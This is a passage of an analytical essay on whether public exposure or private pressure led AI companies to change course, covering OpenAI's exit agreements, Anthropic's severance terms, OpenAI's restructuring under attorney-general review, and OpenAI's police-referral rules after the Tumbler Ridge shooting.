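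It is harder to tell what Altman knew. Gizmodo thought the documents suggested he knew about the provision, while Business Insider wrote more cautiously that Vox's story called his denial into question. The cautious reading is better, because his signature proves only that he had the chance to read the clauses, and chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. On the other hand, an employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and a lawyer is more likely to point out an unusual clause to the person signing. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI didn't answer directly. Kwon's signature is stronger evidence of knowledge than Altman's, because the letter Kwon signed stated the threat plainly.

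None of these signatures shows whether OpenAI had begun revising its paperwork in April 2024. Executives could have ordered a revision that month whether they had known about the clause for years or had just discovered it. The signatures matter only because they bear on Altman's credibility. If he was wrong or dishonest about what he knew, his claim in the same post that a revision was under way deserves less weight.

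### Whether OpenAI was already fixing the problem

The evidence that OpenAI was already planning the change consists mainly of statements by Altman and Kwon. Altman's came a day after a damaging story and is weak evidence by itself. Kwon's is somewhat better because he was writing to employees, some of whom had worked on the paperwork and would have known if it were false. He also took the blame for how long the problem had gone unnoticed. But he too had a reason to make the company look as though it had acted first.

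OpenAI's accounts of the timing do not fully agree. The company has said it noticed the problem in February and began updating the documents in April. The April date matches Altman's account of a revision lasting about a month, but Kwon told staff the team had caught the problem only a month before. If the February date is right, OpenAI pressed people during the spring to sign under terms it already knew were faulty.

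OpenAI was still using the old terms after the supposed revision began. The exit papers that Piper published include an agreement from April 29, 2024, with Lightcap's signature. This doesn't rule out a revision, since a company can take weeks to redraft a contract. But OpenAI could have told its staff in one email to stop threatening people's equity in the meantime. The spokesperson's answer on May 17 is also slight evidence against a plan to revise the terms. The spokesperson could easily have told Piper that OpenAI was already rewriting the documents, although the press office may not have known about the work.

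This evidence settles little, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation starts with even odds that a revision was under way before OpenAI had any reason to expect a news story. It assumes that, with a revision under way, Kwon's message was twice as likely as without one, the use of the old terms on April 29 was 60% as likely, and the spokesperson's silence about a revision was 75% as likely. Multiplying the three ratios gives odds of 0.9 to 1, or a probability of about 47%. Someone who trusts Kwon more could reasonably reach 65%, and someone who thinks his message is worthless as evidence would end up near 31%.

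A dated draft of the new agreement would be much better evidence than any of this. OpenAI was well placed to produce one if it existed, but Altman didn't mention one in his post, and neither did Kwon in the part of his message that Vox quoted.

Even if the revision was real, it wouldn't show that OpenAI acted on its own initiative. By these accounts it began around mid-April, when Kokotajlo had just left without signing and at least one other departing employee had challenged the terms with a lawyer's help. The team may have "caught" the problem because of their refusals. In that case, private pressure started the fix, and Vox's report sped it up or widened it. Legal risk could also have prompted the fix. Beth Barnes, who had signed the agreement and now leads research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later wrote that lawyers had advised her the agreement was unlikely to be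 enforceable.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign also makes it harder to tell when the publicity began. He had discussed his lost equity on a public forum, and Vox had asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its first story. A revision that began after either event could have been an attempt to avoid bad publicity.

### The parts of the remedy that went beyond the plan

Altman and Kwon described a plan to fix the paperwork for future departing employees. By May 23, OpenAI had promised considerably more.

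| Change | When OpenAI announced it | Part of the plan it described? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the equity threat from new exit papers | May 18 | Yes |
| Helping past signers who contacted Altman | May 18 | No, Altman offered it as an addition |
| Removing non-disparagement clauses from new exit papers | May 22 | Unclear |
| Releasing past signers without their having to ask | May 22 | No |
| Guaranteeing that leavers could sell equity whatever they signed or said | Not announced by May 23 | No |

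The general release is the best evidence that publicity made a difference. On May 18, former employees had to tell Sam Altman, the chief executive, that they were worried about their promise not to criticise him. Many would have hesitated to do that while he controlled whether they could sell their equity. Four days later, the company offered to contact them itself. If it had already planned a general release on May 18, Altman would have had good reason to mention it in his apology.

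In those four days, people criticised Altman's offer as inadequate, Vox prepared to publish the documents, and OpenAI's employees demanded answers. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a regular staff meeting on May 22.

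Questions at a staff meeting are private pressure, and they may have worried the executives more than the news coverage did. OpenAI needed to keep these employees, and all of them would be asked to sign the same papers when they left. But many hadn't known about the terms until Vox reported them, because the secrecy clause stopped former colleagues from warning them. So publicity and private pressure probably worked together.

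Without the report, former employees might still have won a release, for example by suing as a group, since the agreement might not have survived in court. But the secrecy clause made it risky for them to find one another, and a lawsuit would have taken far longer than six days. Publicity therefore very probably explains why OpenAI released people who had already signed in May 2024. The evidence that publicity caused the equity fix is much weaker, because that fix may have been coming anyway.

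Critics also didn't get everything they wanted from the publicity. When Vox asked whether OpenAI would shut former employees out of tender offers, a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company didn't expect this to change. The spokesperson didn't promise that they could sell regardless of what they signed or said. The release also had legal gaps. Barnes received an informal email about it, but her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides.

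### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem and began changing its contracts before anyone had publicly accused it. In mid-2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in early July. In comments that LessWrong collects in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, he acknowledged that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but said it had never tied them to vested equity. Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed that this was the company's official position.

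McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had been removing these terms from its standard agreements since June 1. If so, Habryka's accusation can't have prompted that work. But June 1 was 15 days after Vox's first report about OpenAI and nine days after OpenAI wrote to its former staff. Anthropic may have feared a similar story, or its managers may have read the coverage and realised that their own standard terms were objectionable. McCandlish said only that the company had come to see that the terms conflicted with its mission, which fits both explanations.

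Anthropic disclosed the change only after Habryka's post, and one reader asked why it hadn't done so when the OpenAI story broke. Without the post, outsiders might never have learned that the company had changed its standard contracts. This is the sort of change the public record misses, but there is no evidence that a private request prompted it, so it can't be counted as a quiet fix.

McCandlish also wrote that people who had already signed were now free to say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the agreements against anyone raising safety concerns. He didn't claim that the company had made either concession before Habryka's post. At both companies, the changes that executives described as already under way concerned future contracts, and the known concessions to past signers came after exposure. A company that wants to hire people has a reason to improve its future contracts, but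 it gains much less by freeing people who have already left.

Habryka and McCandlish also disagreed about the old terms. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could disclose them. Habryka called this a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew about were explicit on this point. Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed that his own agreement clearly forbade him to reveal its existence, but thought McCandlish might not have known about it. McCandlish then clarified that he wasn't denying that Anthropic had offered such agreements.

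Nanda had signed in return for a cash payment and had no equity at risk. After the thread began, he asked Anthropic to release him, and it freed him from both the ban on criticism and the secrecy clause. His private request worked, but the company was already answering public criticism when he made it. Some former OpenAI employees also won release through private requests during a period of public criticism. Piper wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that people who had signed before 2019 didn't always receive a release email, but could reliably get one by writing to the human resources department. Neither example shows how the companies would have responded a year earlier.

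### How the contracts filter the evidence

A ban on criticism mostly hides private requests that failed, but secrecy clauses can also hide those that succeeded. In 2022, Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to help Nanda negotiate his severance agreement, and he got some of its terms changed, though he didn't object to the ban on criticism. The agreement required him to keep its terms, its existence and the circumstances of his departure confidential, so outsiders couldn't learn for two years that Anthropic had agreed to his requests. Another employee reportedly did object to the ban, and Anthropic refused to remove it, which stayed out of public view for even longer.

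The people who remain free to speak are unusual. Kokotajlo could talk about OpenAI because he was willing to give up most of his family's wealth, and he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Someone who had persuaded OpenAI to fix a problem and left on good terms would have had much less reason to give up that money. Testimony from people who refused to sign therefore tends to make private pressure look hopeless. But some of the signers who stayed silent may also have seen private pressure fail.

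The aftermath of OpenAI's release shows that silence can mislead. On May 30, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted over 500 people who might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. The post suggested that OpenAI probably hadn't contacted everyone. Piper disagreed. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had freed them, as did many others. She had heard from nobody who had signed after 2019 and was still bound, apart from people with mutual agreements.

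Piper's group of six is better evidence than the public count. If OpenAI had released a random half of its former staff, the chance that all six would be among them would be 1 in 64, or less than 2%. If it had released 80%, the chance would be about 26%. The six therefore make it unlikely that OpenAI skipped half of its former employees, but they don't rule out that it skipped a fifth. They also weren't a random sample, although Piper saw no characteristic that OpenAI could have used to single them out.

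Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had been bound by one of the agreements, thought that some people did not announce their release because they were worried about remaining legal risks, while others wanted to stay out of a controversy or had no wish to criticise the company anyway. The company's email lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 therefore felt unable to say publicly that the ban was gone, and wrote to OpenAI for permission first.

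It is also unclear how much the ban had silenced people. Hilton suspected that some signers had never noticed it. Barnes had assumed it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and couldn't recall the threat of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She thought signing had probably influenced her a little, because she wanted labs to trust her to keep her word.

In Barnes's experience, other things did more to discourage criticism. Researchers worried that a lab might stop collaborating with them or make life harder for friends who still worked there, and many wanted to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. Above all, ordinary confidentiality agreements already prohibited criticism based on anything a person had seen inside a lab. OpenAI's release left those agreements in place. Kokotajlo, who never signed the exit papers, was still bound by the confidentiality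 terms he had accepted when he joined. A former employee may now be free to call OpenAI reckless but still unable to reveal which warnings its managers ignored and which they acted on.

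## OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

Giving up its plan to restructure could have cost OpenAI far more than releasing former staff from their promises, which it could do by sending some emails, because investors had made billions of dollars conditional on a new structure. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit parent's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, and in October it accepted further conditions from Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Former employees, charities and Elon Musk had all attacked the plan in public. But Jennings and Bonta were also negotiating with OpenAI in private, and they could go to court to stop the plan.

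### The plan, the reversal and the final terms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped the profits that investors could take, and left the nonprofit's board in control.

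On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI's stated reason was that investors wanted ordinary shares. According to *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, the company had raised over $46 billion since October 2024, and investors could reportedly ask for most of it back if the restructuring missed its deadlines.

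On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI still planned to create the PBC and abolish the profit caps.

People disagreed about how much OpenAI had given up. Fortune (2025) called "about-face" an understatement. But OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, and Altman said investors were happy to keep funding the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. The finance chief of SoftBank, a large investor, said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed". Obsolete explained why investors might not mind the new plan. The old structure put the company's duty to the mission before any duty to make a profit, whereas directors of a PBC have to weigh the two. If investors lost little from the reversal, it didn't take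 much pressure to bring it about.

The final terms of October 28, 2025, were stricter. On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model. These terms may have resulted from different pressure than the reversal in May did.

### What happened in public and in private

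| Period | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | The press reports that OpenAI may become a for-profit company. Musk asks a court to halt the restructuring. OpenAI announces its plan. | On October 9, Jennings opens a review. She writes to OpenAI's lawyers that month. |
| January to March 2025 | The press reports that California is investigating. Musk offers $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The court refuses to halt the restructuring. | OpenAI reportedly considers giving the nonprofit special voting powers. |
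| April 2025 | More than 50 California nonprofit leaders petition Bonta. Former employees support Musk's case in a court filing. On April 23, campaigners publish an open letter. | On April 17, the same open letter goes to both attorneys general. |
| May 2025 | On May 5, OpenAI announces the reversal. Campaigners reply on May 12. | OpenAI's board decides that the nonprofit will keep control. On May 15, OpenAI's lawyers write to Bonta. |
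| June to September 2025 | More than 100 people and groups sign a letter demanding transparency. | Officials review the new plan and negotiate. Bonta speaks to Altman about children's safety. |
| October 2025 | OpenAI and both officials announce the final terms. | OpenAI gives California formal notice, then signs an agreement. |

The officials pressed OpenAI in private talks, but OpenAI couldn't refuse an attorney general as easily as it had refused departing employees who asked for more time. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state law that makes Bonta responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California.

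The reversal came 12 days after campaigners published their open letter. The timing is weak evidence that the letter caused it, because a reversal in almost any week that spring would have closely followed some public criticism. By May 5, the officials had also been involved for seven months, and long negotiations often end without a new event prompting the decision.

### OpenAI's explanation

Taylor wrote in May that the board had made its decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. He didn't mention Musk, the former employees or the open letter.

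OpenAI had good reason to credit the officials whether or not they had changed its mind, because it still needed them not to object to the new plan. Suppose it was 95% likely to credit them if they had been decisive and 75% likely if it had acted for some other reason. The fact that it credited them would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which would raise the probability that they were decisive from 50% to only 56%.

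We can infer even less from OpenAI's silence about Musk. OpenAI was fighting him in court, where he could have used an admission that his lawsuit had forced the change. In April 2026, it asked both attorneys general to investigate him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Crediting an open letter would also have encouraged people to write more of them.

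The "civic leaders" Taylor credited may have been advisers OpenAI had chosen, critics who had campaigned against it, or both. In April 2025, OpenAI appointed a commission of advisers on its charitable work, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta. But its lawyers also used the phrase for the people who had petitioned Bonta.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Bonta, is better evidence than the announcement. It says the board had "decided this month" to leave the nonprofit in control. Bonta's office was reviewing the restructuring and relying on information from OpenAI, so giving it a false date would have been risky. If the date is right, the board hadn't formally decided before the April letters, which counts against the explanation that OpenAI had planned the change anyway. Board members could still have agreed informally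 in March and voted in May.

The same letter is also misleading about OpenAI's earlier plan. The petitioners had written on April 9 that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work, and the lawyers replied that this was "just not true". OpenAI had abandoned the idea by May 15, but on April 9 its public plan was still for the PBC to run and control the business. As Obsolete pointed out, OpenAI was criticising the petitioners for describing its plan accurately. A company that presents a reversal as continuity avoids admitting that its critics were right, or that its original plan may have been unlawful.

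Jennings supports OpenAI's account of the officials' role. Her office wrote in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) that the reversal followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. But elected officials also like to take credit. When the deal closed in October, Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of the discussions. OpenAI (2026) repeated in a court filing that the final deal followed "substantial negotiations" with both officials. By then it had a new reason to emphasise the negotiations, because it was using the officials' approval to argue that the court shouldn't undo the restructuring.

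The signed agreement with California deserves more weight than any of these statements. Bonta's decision not to object depended on commitments listed in it, and OpenAI could face legal action for breaking them. This is strong evidence that the officials influenced the October terms, but it doesn't show why the board changed its mind in May.

### What the Musk litigation revealed

Musk's lawsuit could have produced much better evidence, such as board minutes or testimony under oath about the decision. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept most of this subject out of the trial. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that they had negotiated with the attorneys general, but not to give details. It also excluded the documents in which the two attorneys general set out the outcome. Neither side had called anyone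 from either attorney general's staff, so the jury would have heard only one party's account of the negotiations.

Musk had asked the judge to exclude this evidence. His case mainly concerned earlier changes at OpenAI, and his lawyer told her that the attorneys general had "nothing to do with the issues". In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury found that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury didn't rule on the merits of his complaint.

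OpenAI's filing on the October deal describes the negotiations in one sentence and quotes no internal emails or minutes about the reversal. So even after a trial, the best account of why the board changed its mind comes from OpenAI and Jennings, who both had reasons to credit the officials.

### Three counterfactuals

OpenAI would probably have had to keep some form of nonprofit control even if nobody had campaigned for it. An official responsible for protecting a charity has an obvious reason to object when the charity plans to give up control of one of the world's most valuable private companies, and Jennings opened her review six months before the April letters. Her office says that from the start she wanted to put safety before profit, keep the nonprofit in control and make sure it was treated fairly. The office published this account after she had secured commitments on all three, so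 it may make her early aims look clearer than they were.

The April campaign would probably have failed without officials who could block OpenAI's deal, because campaigners could embarrass the company but investors could ask for billions of dollars back. In a letter to both attorneys general, the consumer group Public Citizen mentioned a series of earlier letters to California's attorney general, in which it had argued that OpenAI no longer operated as a nonprofit and should be dissolved. OpenAI went ahead with its December plan anyway.

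Musk's lawsuit was a more serious threat. The judge refused to halt the restructuring because she thought it was a "toss-up" whether OpenAI's assets were held in a charitable trust. But Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she offered a quicker trial in autumn 2025, given the public interest at stake. A trial then could have disrupted OpenAI's schedule, since the first investor deadline reportedly fell at the end of that year. The threat came from the court's power to stop the deal, and Musk could have posed it without any publicity.

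Without the officials or a campaign, most of the December plan would probably have gone through. But OpenAI had its own reason to give the nonprofit some power. In February 2025, shortly after Musk's bid, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. The campaign group Not For Private Gain cites this report in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit's sole right to appoint the PBC's directors would serve the same purpose, so either the officials' objections or the fear of a takeover might have been enough to produce that part of the outcome. Fear of a takeover doesn't explain why OpenAI agreed to ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions.

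### Publicity that worked through officials

Press coverage brought Jennings into the case. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) quoted her first letter to OpenAI's lawyers, in which she said she was writing in response to reports of the plan. A year later, her office gave the same explanation. Her letter is good evidence because she wrote it before anyone knew how the dispute would end. The news reports alerted an official who could stop the plan, so they could have an effect without shaming OpenAI.

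But Jennings would have learned of OpenAI's plan anyway, because the company announced it about 11 weeks after she opened her review. The press reports may therefore have given her only an 11-week head start, or a longer one if leaks forced OpenAI to make the announcement.

The effect of the April letters is harder to judge. More than 30 people signed the open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and, according to Goldman (2025) in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, nine former OpenAI employees. The campaigners sent it to the two attorneys general six days before publishing it. They argued over 25 pages that the plan could be unlawful and that the officials should investigate and, if necessary, remove directors. The officials' lawyers could have used these arguments even if no newspaper had printed them.

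OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page reply to the separate petition from California nonprofits, so the company clearly thought he might take the campaigners seriously. The reply also quoted the former employees' court filing, which had called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard". But the lawyers wrote it ten days after the reversal, so it doesn't show that either document had influenced the board.

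The strongest sign of influence is the rule about safety decisions. In May, after the reversal, Not For Private Gain suggested writing a guarantee into the PBC's founding document that the mission would come before profit. The October terms put such a guarantee there, which is unusual for a PBC, though it covered only safety and security. But lawyers trying to protect a charity's mission could easily have thought of it themselves. If the similarity was twice as likely with the campaigners' influence as without it, the probability of influence would rise from 50% to 67%.

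The campaign may also have made it politically easier for the officials to stand firm. Both are elected Democrats, and Obsolete noted that Musk had become toxic among Democrats. Bonta's office had refused to let Musk sue in California's name, partly because he owned a competing company. Hinton was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk", and officials could support that effort without appearing to help Musk. Publicity could plausibly have strengthened their demands in this way, but the officials' agreements and announcements don't confirm it. In her announcement, Jennings thanked Bonta and his staff and mentioned no campaigners, although she too had reason to present the result as her own work.

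### Who obtained which terms

Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the officials' agreements. The evidence about where they came from varies a lot.

| Outcome | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them | Both attorneys general, perhaps helped by campaigners and OpenAI's fear of a takeover |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Both attorneys general, perhaps using the campaigners' proposal |
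| The PBC adopts the OpenAI Charter | Delaware |
| Headquarters stay in California | California |
| OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers | Probably California, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide |
| Advance notice of major changes and regular meetings with officials | The attorneys general |
| The nonprofit gets a stake of about 26% | Unclear |
| Investors' profits are no longer capped | OpenAI and its investors |

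The Charter has the clearest source. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got".

OpenAI had probably already decided to give the nonprofit the power to remove directors when the campaigners recommended it on May 12, though the order of events makes it look like a win for them. OpenAI's lawyers confirmed the power to Bonta on May 15, and three days is very little time for a company to adopt a recommendation and put it in a legal letter.

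Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta had spoken to Altman about children's safety before September 24, 2025. In the resulting clause, OpenAI promises only that it "will continue" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, so the clause may have changed little. The headquarters clause may not have changed much either, because OpenAI was already based in California.

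The notice and meeting requirements are better examples of what private bargaining achieved. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes, such as a new mission for the PBC, and senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. A company is unlikely to volunteer for this much supervision. These terms count against the strong claim that only publicity moves AI labs, since the officials could threaten to block the deal with or without publicity. They don't show that a private request would work for someone without that power.

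Several people pushed for the nonprofit to receive more money. Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that one of her aims was to give it enough capital to fulfil its mission. The Markup (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had valued the nonprofit's control of OpenAI at $30 billion or more, and Musk's $97.4 billion bid gave advocates a much higher figure to cite. The nonprofit's reported stake rose from about $30 billion in January 2025 to $130 billion in October, much of it because OpenAI had become more valuable. The January figure was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used, and the same share would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion by October. The increase in the nonprofit's share therefore accounts for between $35 billion and $85 billion of the final stake, but public evidence doesn't show who persuaded OpenAI to increase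 the share.

Some critics thought the officials had won very little. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. With one exception, the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the business when the deal closed. Campaigners had also objected publicly to losing the profit caps and the nonprofit's exclusive right to govern AGI, and the final terms restored neither. Whether the officials never asked for them or OpenAI refused, the public campaign wasn't enough to save them.

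## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's rules for alerting police

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then herself. Ten days later, the press reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June for describing gun violence, and that its staff had debated whether to alert the police. Within a week, the company promised Canadian ministers several changes. But it also told them that it had already loosened its rules for contacting police and would have reported her under the new ones. If the new rules predate the attack, OpenAI made its most important change before anyone had exposed its handling of the account.

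### From the ban to the lawsuits

Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report. OpenAI banned the account and told no one outside the company.

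Managers decided not to alert police because they thought the case fell below OpenAI's threshold. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence. OpenAI also said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family, according to an article archived in the AI Incident Database.

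The main events of 2026 were:

- **February 10:** Van Rootselaar kills her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school. About 25 other people are injured.
- **February 11:** OpenAI officials attend a previously scheduled meeting with a representative of British Columbia about opening a Canadian office. They don't mention the banned account, according to The Post Millennial's *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter’s ChatGPT history*, though they may not yet have known who the shooter was.
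- **February 12:** OpenAI begins contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). After police name the shooter, it discovers that she had opened a second account, and it gives them that too.
- **February 20:** The first press reports appear. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) is out by that evening in North America.
- **February 23 and 24:** Solomon summons OpenAI's safety officials to Ottawa. He and three other ministers meet them and say afterwards that they are "disappointed".
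- **February 26:** O'Leary sends her letter.
- **Early March:** Altman makes further promises to Solomon.
- **Late April:** Altman apologises to the town, 72 days after the attack. OpenAI publishes its referral criteria on April 28, and seven families sue the following day.
- **September:** Thirty more people who were at the school sue. So does British Columbia.

### When the rules changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral rules "over the past several months" and had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and policing "several months ago". Reviewers could now treat violence as potentially imminent even if a user hadn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. She added that OpenAI would report the June account under these rules "if it were discovered today".

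She gave no exact dates. Global News asked OpenAI when the changes had taken effect, after getting no answer to several earlier requests (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). OpenAI must have made the changes between June 2025, when its reviewers applied the stricter test, and February 26, 2026. According to Mother Jones (2026), OpenAI wrote in an August 2025 post that it might tell police about "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The post doesn't narrow the range, because the looser rules also require an imminent risk, so OpenAI could have written that sentence before or after the change.

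O'Leary wrote 16 days after the attack, so "several months ago" must mean before it. But she used that phrase for the start of the work with experts, and she didn't say when OpenAI adopted the looser test. OpenAI could have consulted the experts in autumn and adopted the test after the shooting.

The company's refusal to give a date looks suspicious, but any date would have been awkward. A date after February 10 would have meant the change came too late to show foresight. A date in autumn 2025 would have led the victims' families to ask why nobody had rechecked the accounts OpenAI had recently banned under the stricter test, and O'Leary mentioned no such check.

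Her statement is still better evidence than the claims by OpenAI's executives in 2024 that they were already fixing the company's exit agreements, because she was writing to ministers who were threatening to legislate, and the experts could have contradicted her. Suppose her letter was three times as likely if OpenAI had adopted the looser test before the attack as if it had not, and the refusal to give a date was 80% as likely. Starting from even odds, the odds that OpenAI had adopted the test before the attack would then be 2.4 to 1, or a probability of about 71%. If the letter was only twice as likely, the probability would be about 62%.

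| Change | Period | What is known about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Experts help OpenAI refine its referral criteria | Before the attack | O'Leary dates it to "several months ago" |
| Reviewers no longer need a stated target, means and timing | Probably before the attack | O'Leary gives no separate date |
| Experts help to judge difficult cases | Probably before the attack | O'Leary gives no separate date |
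| No known change to the rules | Between the attack and the reports | OpenAI gives police information about the shooter |
| Direct contact point for Canadian police | After the reports | Ministers asked for it |
| Better detection of banned users who return | After the reports | OpenAI had missed the second account |
| Regular checks of the thresholds in automated systems | After the reports | Promised in O'Leary's letter |
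| Further work on the criteria with Canada's government and experts | After the reports | Promised two days after the ministers' meeting |
| More referrals of distressed users to local support | After the reports | An extension of an existing commitment |
| Canadian experts in OpenAI's safety office | After the reports | Solomon says Altman agreed to it in March |
| Referral criteria posted on OpenAI's website | After the reports | Posted the day before seven families sued |

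### What could have caused the earlier revision

If OpenAI loosened its rules before the attack, coverage of the Tumbler Ridge shooting can't have caused the change. The change could be a quiet fix only if someone privately asked for it and the request influenced OpenAI's decision.

Any private pressure to change the rule most likely came from the employees who wanted to call the police in June. They may have kept arguing for a looser test after failing to get that one account reported. Private pressure would then have changed the rule despite failing in the original case, but no public source confirms that this happened.

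Publicity about other violence may also have contributed. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI published its August 2025 post amid press coverage of incidents linked to ChatGPT, including one in which a Connecticut man killed his mother and himself. Someone who thinks labs respond only to exposure could credit that coverage with the revision.

OpenAI also knew privately about an earlier case. In late April 2025 it identified an account that it believed belonged to the suspect in a shooting that had killed two people at Florida State University that month, and it told police. The public learned disturbing details of his chats only a year later. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that a lawsuit on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old gravely injured at Tumbler Ridge, cites this and other cases to argue that OpenAI knew people had used ChatGPT to plan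 violence. Knowing about the Florida case didn't lead OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar's account about two months later, but it may have prompted the review that eventually loosened its test for alerting police.

There is some evidence for an internal cause. A company that changes a rule to satisfy its critics normally wants them to know about it. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that more than 170 mental health experts had helped improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. But it doesn't seem to have told the public about the looser test for police referrals until February 2026. It had another reason to keep quiet, though, because many users would dislike hearing that it had become more willing to report them to the police.

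Whatever its cause, the revision didn't prevent the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI had already closed the June case, and it found the second account only after the attack. It is also unclear whether an earlier referral would have saved anyone. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. Police say she used different guns in the attack.

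### Separating the deaths from the news

The promises that OpenAI made after February 20 look like a clear success for publicity, but the deaths in the shooting might have been enough to persuade the company to change. The reports appeared on a Friday, the ministers met the company the following Tuesday, and O'Leary's letter arrived that Thursday. Eight people had died ten days before the reports.

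Even if no reporter had found out about the banned account, OpenAI's staff would have known that they had banned the killer and missed her second account, and its lawyers would have worried about lawsuits. The company would still have had good reason to get better at detecting banned users who return.

Suppose the June debate had leaked in November 2025, with no attack. Reporters might have ignored it, or they might have written about a company that reads its users' private conversations and considers calling the police on people who have done nothing. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms. Publicity could then have pushed OpenAI to report fewer people. The deaths turned the debate into news and also determined what the public wanted OpenAI to do.

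The ten days between the attack and the reports are the closest available test of how OpenAI would have responded to the deaths without the reports. OpenAI went to the police in that time, but it isn't known to have changed any rule. This is weak evidence that it needed publicity to change its rules, because ten days is a short time to rewrite a safety policy. The Journal's reporters may also have contacted OpenAI well before they published, so it could have been expecting a story for part of that period.

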